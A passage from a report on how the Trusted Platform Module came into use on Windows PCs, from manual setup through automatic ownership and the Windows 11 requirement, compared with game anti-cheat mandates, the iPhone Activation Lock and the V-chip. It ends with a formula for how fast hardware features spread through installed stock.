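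Ke and others on the BitLocker team worked with the PC industry on a replacement, the Physical Presence Interface. Windows leaves a numbered request with the firmware, and the PC restarts. Before Windows loads, the firmware displays the request, and the person at the keyboard accepts or rejects it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Physical Presence Interface Specification FAQ* (2007), the only contact the user needs with the BIOS is "a single key press". Malware can also leave a request, and although it can't press the key, it could still succeed if the user accepted an unexpected prompt. The new interface was therefore slightly less secure than the method it replaced, but much more convenient.

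Microsoft's *SetPhysicalPresenceRequest method of the Win32_Tpm class* lists the requests. Request 1 enables the chip and request 3 activates it. Request 10 does both and allows someone to set an owner, so a user can approve with one key press what had taken three separate commands. None of the requests requires the owner secret, so they also work on a chip whose owner has forgotten it.

The Trusted Computing Group did not require PC makers to adopt the interface, though its FAQ noted that others might. Microsoft in effect did, since computers built to meet its Vista requirements came with firmware that supported it. Microsoft could withhold certification from PCs that did not meet those requirements, a power the consortium lacked when it published its principles on opt-in.

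For a company, the interface moved most of the work from technicians to employees. An administrator could send the request to 10,000 laptops by script, and each employee would press a key at the next restart. Suppose 5% of employees rejected or missed the prompt, and a technician then spent 10 minutes with each. Technicians would spend about 83 hours in total, compared with 1,667 hours if they had to visit every desk. Older PCs without the interface still needed a visit.

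### Waiving the key press

Version 1.20 of the interface, from February 2011, added firmware settings that waive the key press for particular kinds of request. NoPPIProvision covers turning on the chip, and NoPPIClear covers clearing it. If the PC maker sets NoPPIProvision in the factory, a script can request that the firmware enable and activate the chip, and the firmware does so at the next restart without a key press. The PC maker can still ship the chip switched off, as the Trusted Computing Group had recommended, and the company can turn it on without sending someone to each PC.

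The NSA endorsed this interface in its white paper on turning on TPMs. Large customers could already order PCs with the chip switched on, but a waiver in the standard firmware gave companies the same convenience without a special order. The waiver also meant that the PC maker agreed on the buyer's behalf, which the German government's 2012 white paper was meant to prevent.

Windows 8, unlike Windows 7, could change the settings that waive user confirmation for TPM operations. Microsoft made these waivers part of its certification tests for PCs with TPM 1.2. If the firmware still required confirmation, Microsoft told testers to send request 16 to waive it for setup and request 18 to waive it for clearing.

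Clearing is the riskier of the two because it destroys cryptographic keys. Under Microsoft's later rules for TPM 2.0, someone at the keyboard normally has to approve waiving the key press required for clearing, but Windows can restore that requirement without asking.

### What Windows 8 does at first start

Windows 8 automated the rest of the set-up. The PC maker copies Windows onto the disk and clears the TPM. When the buyer turns on the PC and goes through the first-run screens, Windows takes ownership of the chip in the background within a few minutes. It generates the owner secret itself, so the buyer sees no wizard and has no password to print.

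Microsoft's *TPM OOBE Provisioning* describes a certification test for PC makers that fails if Windows has taken ownership of the TPM before the first-run screens end. (Microsoft calls these screens the "out-of-box experience", or OOBE.) If the maker forgets to clear the chip, it keeps an owner from an earlier installation, and the buyer's copy of Windows reports it as ready "with reduced functionality".

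Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* explains that Windows 8 reports a TPM as "Ready", "Ready with reduced functionality" or "Not ready". Previously, an administrator had to work out which of eight modes the chip was in. Windows 8 also let management programs check in advance whether setting up a particular chip would need a person there. If the chip was off and the maker had not waived the required key press, someone still had to go through the old wizard, with its restart and prompt.

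Automatic ownership began before Windows 10, as the Windows 8 certification test shows. A later edition of Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* dates it from Windows 10, probably because that edition leaves out versions that Microsoft had stopped supporting.

Automatic set-up could also fail in new ways. Some companies wanted Windows to back up the owner secret to Active Directory but still ran that directory on Windows Server 2008 R2. Windows 8 stored the secret in a different place, so these companies had to extend the directory's database first. Otherwise, set-up failed and their chips stayed "Not ready".

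The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Adds Security to Platforms Using Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012* (December 2012) predicted that automatic set-up would make the TPM "significantly more useful to IT managers". Automatic set-up did remove their largest labour cost, but they still lacked most of what they needed for attestation.

### Who holds the owner secret

Windows 8 still used an owner secret. On a PC outside a company network, Windows stored it in the registry, the database of settings on the PC's own disk. BitLocker protected that copy while the PC was off, but a malicious user who found the PC unlocked might be able to read it. Microsoft therefore recommended setting such PCs to lock after 30 seconds without activity. Few people would tolerate a laptop that locked while they were reading a page. The alternative was to remove the full secret from the registry.

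Microsoft's *Manage TPM lockout* says that Windows takes ownership of the TPM at first start and does not keep the owner password. This became the default with Windows 10 version 1607, the Anniversary Update of August 2016. In *TPM Provisioning in Windows 10*, the forum user someotherguy relayed from Microsoft that the password is random and that Windows saves it nowhere and no longer backs it up to Active Directory. If someone clears the chip, Windows takes ownership again with a new random password.

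A company that needed to know the owner password had to turn off automatic set-up and run its own script. The post's sample script set the password to "password", with a suggestion that administrators might want to change it. According to the post, Lenovo's factory shipped its TPMs enabled and cleared, which is close to the "on but unowned" state that would have saved companies a lot of work ten years earlier.

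Windows gave up only part of its authority over the chip. Microsoft's *TPM Group Policy settings* distinguishes the full owner secret of a TPM 1.2 from two delegated secrets that carry less authority. Version 1607 kept the delegated secrets, which are enough to create a storage root key and identity keys for attestation. Windows can therefore start using attestation on a PC whose user has never heard of it, as critics feared in 2003. As a precaution, Windows can create a separate identity key for each purpose, so that two services cannot easily match their records.

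A TPM stops accepting PINs after too many wrong ones. Ending this lockout early requires the owner's authorisation, which by default nobody had once the full secret was discarded. From version 1703, Windows therefore kept the equivalent secret for TPM 2.0 chips, at least until another part of Windows took charge of it or deleted it.

Microsoft also shortened the time a TPM 2.0 takes to clear one wrong guess from its count, from two hours under the Windows 8 settings to 10 minutes now. A thief can therefore try about 52,600 PINs in a year instead of 4,400. But Microsoft raised the minimum length of a BitLocker PIN from four digits to six at the same time, so trying every PIN of the minimum length now takes about 19 years instead of a little over two.

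### Three hierarchies in TPM 2.0

Windows had automated the set-up of the TPM 1.2, but the chip's design was still awkward. A TPM 1.2 has a single owner, whose secret governs both the disk keys and the identity keys, and its enabled and active flags apply to the whole chip. In version 2.0, the Trusted Computing Group replaced this arrangement with three hierarchies, each a separate family of keys with its own password, access rules and on/off switch. The group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) assigns the hierarchies to three parties, who may in practice be the same person or company.

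| Hierarchy | Who controls it | What it is for | At each restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The PC maker's firmware | The firmware's own keys, and control over the other two hierarchies | On, with an empty password |
| Storage | The owner | Keys that protect the owner's data, such as a disk key | On, with the owner's password unchanged |
| Endorsement | A "privacy administrator" | Keys that identify the chip | On, with the administrator's password unchanged |

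The platform hierarchy lets the firmware use the chip whether or not anyone has set it up. When the PC starts, this hierarchy is on and its password is empty. The firmware runs first and is expected to set a long random password before any other software can access the hierarchy. It can then use the chip's cryptography for its own work, such as checking that an update comes from the manufacturer before installing it. According to the specification, the reason for this arrangement is mainly cost, since the firmware needs much the same functions that the TPM already has.

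Taking ownership of a 2.0 chip means replacing three empty passwords: one for the storage hierarchy, one for the endorsement hierarchy and one for resetting the chip after too many wrong guesses. Because an empty password is valid, software can create a storage key and seal a disk key on a chip that nobody has claimed, which was not possible with version 1.2. Under the specification, the operating system is expected to change the passwords and manage them for the owner. The specification also describes how to permanently disable a password by setting it to a large random number and discarding the number.

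Each hierarchy has a seed, a large random number that never leaves the chip. The chip derives its top-level keys from the seed, and the same seed with the same settings always produces the same key. This helps with the missing endorsement keys that Segall complained of. A manufacturer can generate an endorsement key in the factory, issue a certificate for it and ship the chip without storing the key pair. When the owner later enters the same settings, the chip produces the key that matches the certificate. Clearing the chip replaces the storage seed, which destroys the owner's keys, but keeps the endorsement seed.

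A disabled TPM 1.2 chip stays disabled after a restart. On a TPM 2.0 chip, the switches for storage and endorsement go back to "on" at every restart, so keeping either one off requires firmware that turns it off again each time. The Trusted Computing Group had recommended in 2003 that chips arrive with everything off, but ten years later it had designed one that starts with everything on.

Separate switches allowed the compromise that Schoen had argued for, in which people keep sealed storage and do without attestation. If the firmware turned off only the endorsement hierarchy, a user could still encrypt the disk with the chip, but software could no longer use the keys that prove which chip it is. Microsoft ruled this out as the normal state of a Windows PC. Its *Trusted Execution Environment ACPI Profile*, which sets firmware rules for Windows 8 machines with TPM 2.0, requires both the endorsement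 and storage hierarchies to be on by the time Windows starts to load.

The same rules made most of the Physical Presence Interface obsolete. On a 2.0 chip, the old requests to enable the chip, activate it or allow it to have an owner do nothing. The firmware must still report that they succeeded, presumably so that existing scripts would not stop with an error. Only requests to clear the chip still change it, and they need a key press unless someone has waived that requirement. Manufacturers could waive it permanently on machines with Connected Standby, which stay online while asleep, as phones do.

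### On by default from July 2016

None of this helped a buyer whose PC had no TPM 2.0, or had one that the maker had turned off. But Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* states that since 28 July 2016 all new device models "must implement and enable by default TPM 2.0". The rule covers the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 10, and it also applies to an existing model if the maker gives it a major update, such as a new processor.

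Microsoft enforced the rule through hardware certification, as a statement in TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* shows. Under the text of the rule, a maker could keep producing an older model unchanged, and PCs already in use were unaffected. This is narrower than the statement's phrase "all shipping devices", which suggests that every PC sold after the date had to comply.

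The rule changed consumer PCs the most. Most business PCs already had a TPM, but TechRadar noted that consumer machines often did not. The rule did not distinguish between business and home PCs, although doing so might have satisfied privacy advocates. Microsoft also expected TPM 2.0 to reduce the need for special configurations in countries whose cryptography rules had led some makers to leave the chip out.

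The rule had large exceptions. The TPM stayed optional for most versions of Windows Server 2016, which helps explain why Lansweeper found so few TPMs in servers five years later. gHacks' *Find out if your computer supports TPM* pointed out that the rule would not affect computers that people built themselves. Manufacturers could leave the TPM off motherboards sold separately, because a motherboard alone is not a Windows PC.

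### Automatic disk encryption

A TPM that is on and owned does not encrypt files by itself. For years, Windows users had to turn on BitLocker themselves, if their edition included it. Device Encryption, which Microsoft brought to ordinary PCs with Windows 8.1 in 2013, removed that step on some machines. It uses the same technology as BitLocker but is also available in the Home editions. When the user signs in with a Microsoft account on suitable hardware, Windows turns on encryption and backs up the recovery key to Microsoft's cloud.

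Automatic encryption needed a way of sealing the key that would keep working after ordinary updates. Device Encryption seals the key to measurements of who signed each start-up program, which stay the same when Microsoft updates its boot loader. If Windows had used the exact hash of each program, an update could have locked people out of disks they did not know were encrypted.

For years "suitable hardware" meant a PC with Modern Standby, the successor to Connected Standby. That requirement excluded many desktops and cheaper laptops. Windows 11 version 24H2, released in October 2024, dropped it, along with a check for ports through which an attacker could plug in a device and read the PC's memory. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker overview*, these changes made more devices eligible for both automatic and manual encryption.

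The wider rule mainly affects new PCs and fresh installations, since upgrading an existing PC to 24H2 does not normally encrypt its disk. Some of the newly eligible machines are easier for a skilled thief to attack through their ports, but encryption protects them much better than before against a thief who just removes the disk.

### The Windows 11 launch

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Owners of fast, recent PCs ran Microsoft's compatibility checker, PC Health Check, and learned that their machines did not qualify. The first version often did not show why, and Microsoft withdrew it within days.

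Many of these PCs already had a working TPM. Intel and AMD had been building TPM functions into their processors for years, but motherboard makers usually shipped them switched off. Microsoft acknowledged in its instructions for turning on the TPM that this was true of most retail motherboards bought by people who built their own PCs. The owner had to open the BIOS menu and find a setting that might be called "Intel PTT" or "AMD fTPM" rather than "Trusted Platform Module". Some people instead looked for separate TPMs to plug into the motherboard, and resellers sharply raised the prices of these parts.

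These owners were doing in 2021 what Ke had tried to spare Vista users. They couldn't use the Physical Presence Interface, because Windows can't send a request about a TPM that the firmware hides from it.

Some owners also had to switch their PC from the older "legacy" BIOS mode to the newer one, because Microsoft does not support TPM 2.0 in legacy mode. If Windows had been installed in legacy mode, they had to convert the disk with a Microsoft tool before switching, or Windows would not start.

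Asus and other motherboard makers soon released BIOS updates that turned on the processor's TPM by default, so users only had to install one update and restart. The makers could have shipped the boards that way from the start, but before Windows 11 few customers had any reason to ask for it.

Microsoft kept the requirement. In December 2024, ten months before support for Windows 10 was due to end, Hosking (2024) again described TPM 2.0 on Microsoft's Tech Community site as a key minimum requirement. In the organisations that Lansweeper scans, Windows 11 had reached 78.8% of Windows devices by July 2026. At the rate of the preceding months, the share has probably passed 80% as of late 2026.

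### What automation cost

Owners of PCs with AMD's Ryzen processors reported that turning on the processor's TPM made the picture and sound freeze for a moment, in some cases several times a day. AMD acknowledged the fault in March 2022. Its firmware TPM stores data in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, and exchanges with that chip occasionally took so long that the whole PC paused. Motherboard makers began releasing AMD's fix in BIOS updates that May.

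Until then, AMD suggested using a separate TPM on boards that had a socket for one. People with encrypted disks had to turn off the encryption before switching, since the new chip would not have their keys. Linux ran into the same fault in 2023, after a change made it routinely fetch random numbers from the TPM. Its developers then stopped using AMD's firmware TPMs for that purpose. The fault had gone largely unnoticed while few people had the feature turned on.

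Automatic ownership also suits people who use only Windows. *SiSyPHuS Win10*, a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reports that if someone sets up the TPM under Linux first, Windows 10 does not set it up again, because it does not trust a TPM whose owner comes from another system. The user cannot enter the owner password set under Linux either. Giving Windows full control requires clearing the chip, which destroys any keys Linux had stored under it.

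Lost recovery keys have done more harm. Under the manual process, anyone who turned on BitLocker knew that the disk was encrypted, and Windows made them save or print a recovery key before encryption began. Someone whose PC encrypted itself may find out only when a blue screen asks for the 48-digit key. A new motherboard, a TPM reset or a faulty update can bring up that screen. A Windows security update in July 2024 triggered it on some PCs, and Microsoft warned that those with Device Encryption were more likely to be affected. Microsoft fixed the fault in August.

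Most people in this position can find the key by signing in to their Microsoft account from another device. That doesn't help someone who has lost access to the account, or who bought the PC second-hand from the person who first signed in. Microsoft cannot recreate a missing key, so an owner without the key or a backup loses the files.

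## What changed use when the hardware was already there

It is hard to tell from the TPM alone which change got people to use it, because automatic set-up, the new default and the Windows 11 requirement all arrived within about ten years. Other products help because their makers or governments tried these changes more or less separately. PC game publishers created demand for dormant security features, Apple changed a default on its phones, and the US Congress required every new television to include a parental control but left it off by default.

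| Feature | What changed | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot on gaming PCs | EA required it for a new game in August 2025 | 62.5% of players | 92.5% of players by the end of the game's open beta |
| Anti-theft lock on iPhones | Apple turned it on by default in September 2014 | No direct figure; 22% of smartphone owners had phone-finding software | No figure |
| V-chip in US televisions | Congress required it in new sets from January 2000 | 3% of parents in March 2000 | 7% of parents in 2001, 15% in 2004 |

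### Secure Boot and Battlefield 6

Secure Boot, the firmware feature that blocks untrusted programs during start-up, is separate from the TPM but had a similar problem. In 2025, many PCs that supported it had it turned off. Windows 11 hadn't fixed this, because it requires a working TPM but, as PC Gamer explains, requires only that the PC support Secure Boot, not that it be turned on.

On 4 August 2025, the publisher EA announced in *Secure Boot Information* that its new shooter, Battlefield 6, would require Secure Boot on PCs. EA wanted to block cheats that load before Windows and can then hide from anti-cheat software. It then ran an open beta, a public test of the unfinished game. EA_Leeuw, an EA community manager, reported in *Battlefield 6*, an update on the company's anti-cheat work, that Secure Boot use rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the beta. After the launch, 1.5% of PC players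 still could not turn it on.

These figures leave out anyone who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people tried the beta at the start and 625 of them had Secure Boot on. The share would reach 92.5% if 300 of the other 375 turned it on, or if none of them did and 324 left. The first case is probably much closer to what happened, since the change takes most people a few minutes and EA sent a tank decal to the players who had made it. But EA did not report how many people left. The 1.5% figure has the same weakness, because somebody who failed to get into the beta had little reason to buy the game.

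In its 2026 update for the third season of *Battlefield 6*, EA put the remaining group at 1.24% and attributed most of it to people who were cheating, running bots or faking their hardware's compliance. If EA is right, nearly every honest player who stayed had complied.

EA was slower with the TPM. At launch it listed TPM 2.0 among the system requirements, along with two Windows features that isolate sensitive code (HVCI and VBS), but did not enforce any of them. On 7 August 2026 EA said that a TPM warning had been appearing in the game for a few weeks and that it would start blocking people within a few more. In its *Battlefield 6* update of 28 August, EA explained that cheaters had taken advantage of the relaxed TPM rules, and that it had been working with manufacturers to resolve problems before enforcing them. Players could therefore ignore the TPM requirement for most of the game's first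 year. EA did not say how many met it anyway, which would be very useful to know because these were the same people on the same PCs.

Cheating continued despite nearly universal Secure Boot. EA estimated that cheaters affected about 2% of matches in the week after launch and 5.52% in June 2026. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because EA later revises its estimates (June's began at 5.09%).

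### Call of Duty and attestation

Activision's Call of Duty games use the TPM function that companies had found hardest to get working. When a player connects, Microsoft's cloud attestation service checks the PC's start-up record and security settings, and Activision uses the result to decide which matches the player can join. In a statement reprinted in GamingTrend's *Call of Duty talks RICOCHET and TPM 2.0 alongside other items* (2025), Activision says it uses a cloud check because a PC checking itself can be tricked into giving a false "all clear".

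Activision relies on this attestation at a scale the NSA could not find in corporate networks. Its task is also easier than the one the NSA had in mind. Microsoft runs the verifier, so Activision did not have to build one. The published requirements are a short list of settings, and Activision doesn't require every PC to run the same approved firmware version.

Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* of August 2025 introduced the checks without enforcing them. Players whose PCs weren't ready got notices, and Activision announced it would require both TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot for Black Ops 7, which came out that November. GamesBeat's *Activision says its anti-cheat worked for Call of Duty* stated before the launch that without the two features "you will not be able to play". In December Activision extended the requirement to Warzone, its free game.

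In practice the rule was less strict. In April 2026 Activision was still warning players that failing attestation would "soon" limit what they could play. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* of June 2026 introduced the limits, ten months after the first notices. Players who failed could now play only one playlist in each of the two games, against others who had failed. If one member of a group failed, the whole group did, so a player's friends had a reason to press them to fix the problem. According to Activision's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty*, players who fail are barred from every online mode only in a later game, Modern Warfare 4.

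Faulty firmware may explain some of the delay. On PCs with certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM, attestation failed even though Windows reported a working TPM. Players with these PCs needed a BIOS update. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) described the fault in September, when some motherboard makers had not yet released the update. By October 2026 Activision's support page also listed two ranges of Intel firmware that might need an update, and referred Lenovo owners to the manufacturer. Few programs on home PCs had ever requested an attestation, so little had exposed these faults. A survey that counted the TPMs Windows described as ready would have included all the faulty ones.

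Players whose Windows was installed in legacy mode had to convert the disk, as some people had done for Windows 11, and Activision tells them to turn off BitLocker first. A few people must have turned off their disk encryption to pass a game's security check, and probably not all of them remembered to turn it back on.

Activision describes the pool of players who fail attestation as "small" and gives no percentage, but its willingness to restrict them suggests that the pool is small. The Windows 11 requirement had already got most TPMs switched on by 2026, so Activision could demand attestation without shutting out too many players, which a bank in 2008 could not have done with its customers.

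The games are therefore good evidence that people will go into a BIOS menu for something they want, if they can't get it otherwise. They are weaker evidence about offices, because a player owns the PC, has the BIOS password and wants to play right away. An employee in 2008 usually had no say in whether the TPM was turned on, and no supplier was threatening to cut the company off.

### The anti-theft lock on phones

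In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to its Find My iPhone app, which prevents a thief from setting up a locked phone again without the owner's Apple password. At first, owners had to turn the feature on. Apple made it the default with iOS 8 in September 2014, PYMNTS reports, and a California law requiring a "kill switch" on phones took effect in July 2015. Android was slower, and many of its users were still waiting in June 2015.

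Law enforcement officials had asked for the lock to be on by default because they didn't expect people to turn it on themselves. HuffPost supported their view with a Consumer Reports survey, which found that only 22% of smartphone owners had installed software to find a lost phone and a third used a four-digit PIN. The survey is the closest available estimate of use before the default, though it covers every brand of phone and a related function, not the lock itself. There seems to be no published rate of use after the default.

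According to MacRumors (2015), iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London in the 12 months after Apple introduced the lock. Apple turned the lock on by default only as those 12 months were ending, so the default can't explain nearly all of the fall, which happened while the lock was still opt-in.

An optional lock could have such a large effect because a thief can't tell from the outside whether a phone is locked. Suppose a working stolen phone sells for $200 and a locked one for $20 in parts. If four in ten owners use the lock, the average stolen phone is worth $128, which benefits every iPhone owner, including the six in ten who don't use it. Far more than 22% of iPhone owners may also have turned the lock on, since Apple had put it in an app that many of them already used.

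Some thieves switched brands. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung phones rose while thefts of Apple products fell, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that criminals had learned to look for phones without the lock. Switching can't fully explain the fall in Apple thefts, because total phone thefts fell too. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimates that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, though its two surveys used slightly different methods. In San Francisco, robberies of phones of all kinds fell by 27% in 2014, according to CIO's *Smartphone 'kill switch' effectively thwarts thieves*.

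The default applied for less than four months of 2014, so even these totals are weak evidence of its effect. The city figures also came from officials who were campaigning for kill switches, and thefts may have been falling for other reasons. The phone lock is therefore a poor test of how much a default matters, although campaigners and phone makers had both expected it to matter.

Apple's lock is not a close match for the TPM either. Apple controlled the phone, its operating system and the account behind the lock, so it could deliver the feature and later the default in software. Nobody could do that for a TPM 1.2 chip that needed a person at the keyboard. Disk encryption also protects only the people who use it. A thief who steals laptops for resale takes them whether or not the disks are encrypted, and can still read the files on an unencrypted one.

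### The V-chip

The V-chip reads a rating that broadcasters send with each programme and blocks anything above the level a parent has chosen. US law has required one in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more since 1 January 2000. Figliola (2011) notes in *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, a report for Congress, that using it is optional and that many in the television industry had opposed it because they feared losing viewers and advertising. These opponents had no reason to promote it once it was in the sets.

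Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) is based on a telephone survey of 800 parents. Forty percent had a television with a V-chip. Of those, 53% didn't know they had one, 30% knew but had not used it, and 17% had used it at least once. That last group was 7% of all parents, up from 3% in March 2000. Kaiser inferred the ownership figure by counting every parent who had bought a television since January 2000, though some of those sets may have been too small to need the chip.

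Lack of awareness was only part of the problem. Among parents who knew they had a V-chip, 64% had never programmed it. Half of those who hadn't programmed it said an adult was usually nearby when the children watched, and a quarter said they trusted the children to choose. Only 7% thought it would take too long to set up. In April 1999, 77% of parents without a V-chip had said they would use one if they had it, about twice the share who later did among parents who knew they had one.

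Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had meanwhile given 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10 a new 27-inch television with a V-chip and followed them for a year (Jordan and Woodard, 2003, *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*). They assigned the families at random. In 58 of them, a researcher showed the mother how to program the V-chip and explained the ratings. The other 52 got only a general tour of the set's features. A further 40 families received money and no television, and none of those ever used a V-chip.

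| Result after one year | Shown how to program it (58 families) | General tour only (52 families) |
|---|---|---|
| V-chip on at the final visit | 10% | 6% |
| Tried it, but not on at the final visit | 26% | 17% |
| Never tried it | 64% | 77% |

Jordan and Woodard call the difference in how many families tried the V-chip significant. On the raw counts (21 families against 12), chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so this is suggestive at best. It is much clearer that neither group used the V-chip often. Nine of the 110 families had it on at the end. Another 14 had got it working and turned it off again, and ten had tried and failed.

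The setup was easy to get wrong. Parents had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if they were too slow, and then lock their choices with a password. Several missed the last step and didn't know that this left their settings inactive. Over a third of the families maintained that their television could not block programmes by rating, even after a researcher had told them at home that it could.

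In a follow-up, researchers programmed the V-chip for 28 families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they were very likely to keep using it, seven somewhat likely and two not at all. This is the closest the V-chip came to being on by default, and it suggests that many parents would have accepted that. However, the families had volunteered, and the mothers were only stating their intentions, which had proved unreliable in 1999.

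Use grew later, but more parents also owned a V-chip by then. Figliola reports that 15% of all parents had used it, and 42% of those who knew they had one. These figures probably come from Kaiser's 2004 survey, although she also attributes them to one from 2007. Fox News reports that in Kaiser's October 2006 survey, about four in ten owners knew they had a V-chip, and nearly half of those had used it. That means just under 20% of owners had ever used it, barely more than the 17% in 2001. Gallup found much the same that month for parental controls in general, with most of the parents who knew about them rarely or never using them.

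Like the early TPM, the V-chip came in a product that people bought for other reasons, it arrived turned off, and many owners didn't know about it. The comparison is weaker on need, because a parent can supervise children by sitting in the room, whereas a company with 10,000 laptops has no equivalent way to stop thieves from reading the disks. This makes it harder to attribute the TPM's low use to a lack of need.

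### Speed

EA's requirement raised measured use by 30 percentage points within weeks. The V-chip mandate took more than four years to raise use by 12 points, and most of that came from parents replacing their televisions. Replacement was slow because a television lasts ten years or more. TV Technology's *FCC Just Says No to TV Violence* reports that in 2007, seven years after the mandate began, fewer than half of the sets in American homes had a V-chip.

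This suggests that once the hardware is in place, use can rise very quickly if somebody withholds something people want until they turn the feature on. A rule that only requires the hardware to be installed may leave the rate of use flat for years. Even with that leverage, change can be slower. Activision had as much leverage over its Call of Duty players as EA had over its own players, but it depended on attestation and took ten months to move from notices to restrictions.

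The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Demand wasn't the only cause in the case of the games, because EA and Activision imposed and enforced their own requirement. The games also came after years of defaults had put working TPMs in most PCs, and the same publishers might have failed badly in 2010. The V-chip had no default and little demand, but it was also obscure and very awkward to program, and these causes can't be separated using the surveys. On the phones, most of the measured effect came before the default.

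The rates also measure different things. EA counted PCs that had Secure Boot enabled at the time, while Kaiser counted parents who had ever programmed a V-chip. In the Philadelphia experiment, 30% of families tried the V-chip and 8% had it on a year later. If the same ratio held nationally, about 2% of parents had one on in 2001.

People are also more likely to remember extreme cases, such as a rise to 92.5% or a federally mandated feature that 7% of parents use, because these make good announcements and news stories. Features whose use rose from 30% to 45% over three years are harder to find in print, and there could be many of them. A manufacturer could measure the effect of a default setting much better by shipping otherwise identical machines, turning a feature on in a randomly chosen half, and checking a year later how many owners had changed the setting.

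## How to count deployment time when features ship unused

The TPM took about 9 years to deploy, counting from the 2003 specification to automatic set-up in Windows 8, or about 18 years, counting to the Windows 11 requirement. Both counts are correct, so anyone predicting how long another feature will take has to choose the end date that matches its purpose, then estimate how fast the hardware will spread and how many owners will use it.

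### Seven dates

| Date to record | The TPM |
|---|---|
| Specification | November 2003 for version 1.2, March 2013 for version 2.0 |
| First shipment | By June 2004 for version 1.1b, by 2005 for version 1.2 |
| Most new units have it | By 2010 or 2011 for business PCs; July 2016 for new models of Windows PC |
| Most of the installed base has it | No count for all versions; 52.55% of scanned business workstations had a working TPM 2.0 in September 2021 |
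| Switched on by default | October 2012 for set-up by Windows 8, on PCs that allowed it; July 2016 for new models |
| In use | From late 2006, with BitLocker; no date for most chips |
| Relied on | By 2011 for logins at PwC; no date for most chips |

The 2010 or 2011 entry comes from Dark Reading, which reported that nearly all business PCs then came with a TPM. Only an estimated 1 to 2% of the chips were in use, so a feature can meet "most new units" and still fall far short of "most in use".

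Each date needs to be listed with the version and group of machines it applies to, since the 2016 default, for example, did not cover motherboards sold separately. For use and reliance, it also helps to record when the first machines reached each stage and when most did, though nobody knows the second date for the TPM.

The elapsed time from November 2003 depends heavily on where the count stops.

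| End date | Years since the 2003 specification |
|---|---|
| Microsoft releases BitLocker to businesses (late 2006) | 3 |
| Windows 8 sets up the chip automatically (October 2012) | 9 |
| Microsoft requires an enabled TPM 2.0 in new PC models (July 2016) | 13 |
| Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0 (October 2021) | 18 |
| Activision restricts players whose PCs fail attestation (June 2026) | 23 |

The start date is also debatable. The Trusted Computing Group lists four revisions of version 1.2, and an international standard based on it came out in 2009. Counting from that standard to Windows 8 gives only about 3 years, as does counting from the version 2.0 specification to Microsoft's 2016 rule. A company planning to redesign an established feature might reasonably use the second count, but it would badly mislead a government planning a new feature, because it leaves out the ten years in which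 the industry learned what was wrong with version 1.2.

Counting calendar years also overstates how much experience people have with a dormant feature. By around 2010, 300 million TPMs had shipped. If all of them stayed in service and 1 to 2% were used, each further year added 300 million chip-years of deployment but only 3 to 6 million chip-years of use. Faults in attestation on AMD's chips stayed hidden for years because so few people used it. A claim that a feature has "ten years in the field" should include the number of units on which it was used.

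### How fast the hardware spreads

A simple formula gives the share of units in which a feature is present. Let time 0 be the date from which every new unit has the feature, and suppose that no unit had it before then. The symbols are:

- t is the number of years since time 0.
- N(t) is the number of units in service at time t.
- g is the yearly growth rate of that stock, compounded continuously. A stock that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69.
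- d is the yearly rate at which owners retire units, also continuous.
- P(t) is the share of units in service that have the feature.

The stock grows exponentially:

N(t) = N(0) × exp(gt)

At time 0, all N(0) units lack the feature. Makers add no more units of that kind, and owners gradually retire the existing ones, so the number still in service is:

old units = N(0) × exp(−dt)

Dividing the old units by the whole stock gives the share without the feature, exp(−(g+d)t). The rest have it:

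P(t) = 1 − exp(−(g+d)t)

Growth and retirement have the same effect on this share, because growth dilutes the old units and retirement removes them.

If a stock doubles every year and no units are retired, half the units are new after one year, 75% after two, and 87.5% after three. Presence reaches 90% when the stock is ten times its original size, which takes ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3 years.

New features spread more slowly through PCs. In the Lansweeper scans of business workstations, the share that did not pass the TPM test fell from 47.45% in 2021 to 25.20% in 2023. If the scans were two years apart, g + d was about 0.32 a year, and at that rate a new feature would take about 7 years to reach 90% of PCs. This estimate is rough because the test also required the chip to be switched on, and the set of companies scanned may have changed.

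The formula assumes that owners retire units at random, regardless of age. A company that replaces the oldest quarter of its laptops every year has replaced all its old laptops after four years, but the formula with d = 0.25 and no growth gives only 63%. For a fleet of fixed size with a regular replacement plan, the plan gives a better estimate than the formula. The error matters much less in a stock that grows quickly, because most new units add to the stock rather than replace old ones.

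The other doubtful assumption is that every new unit has the feature from time 0. We can check this against Nvidia's Hopper generation of AI chips, which includes the H100, because a feature built into every chip of a generation spreads through the stock as that generation does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimated each generation's share of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. The table counts time from the end of 2022, when Hopper had just begun to ship.

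| Quarter | Formula, with the long-run growth of 2.3× a year | Formula, with the growth that occurred | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2023 | 57% | 40% | 33% |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 81% | 78% | 77% |

The long-run rate gave a poor estimate for the first year because the stock of Nvidia chips grew by only about 1.7 times in 2023. Even with the correct growth, the formula was 7 points too high because Nvidia was still selling older chips. By the end of the second year, those sales hardly mattered. The formula is therefore likely to be too optimistic at first and fairly accurate later for a feature that arrives with a new generation of chips.

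### From present to relied on

The share of units that somebody relies on is the share present multiplied by one factor for each later stage:

R(t) = P(t) × s × q × u × r

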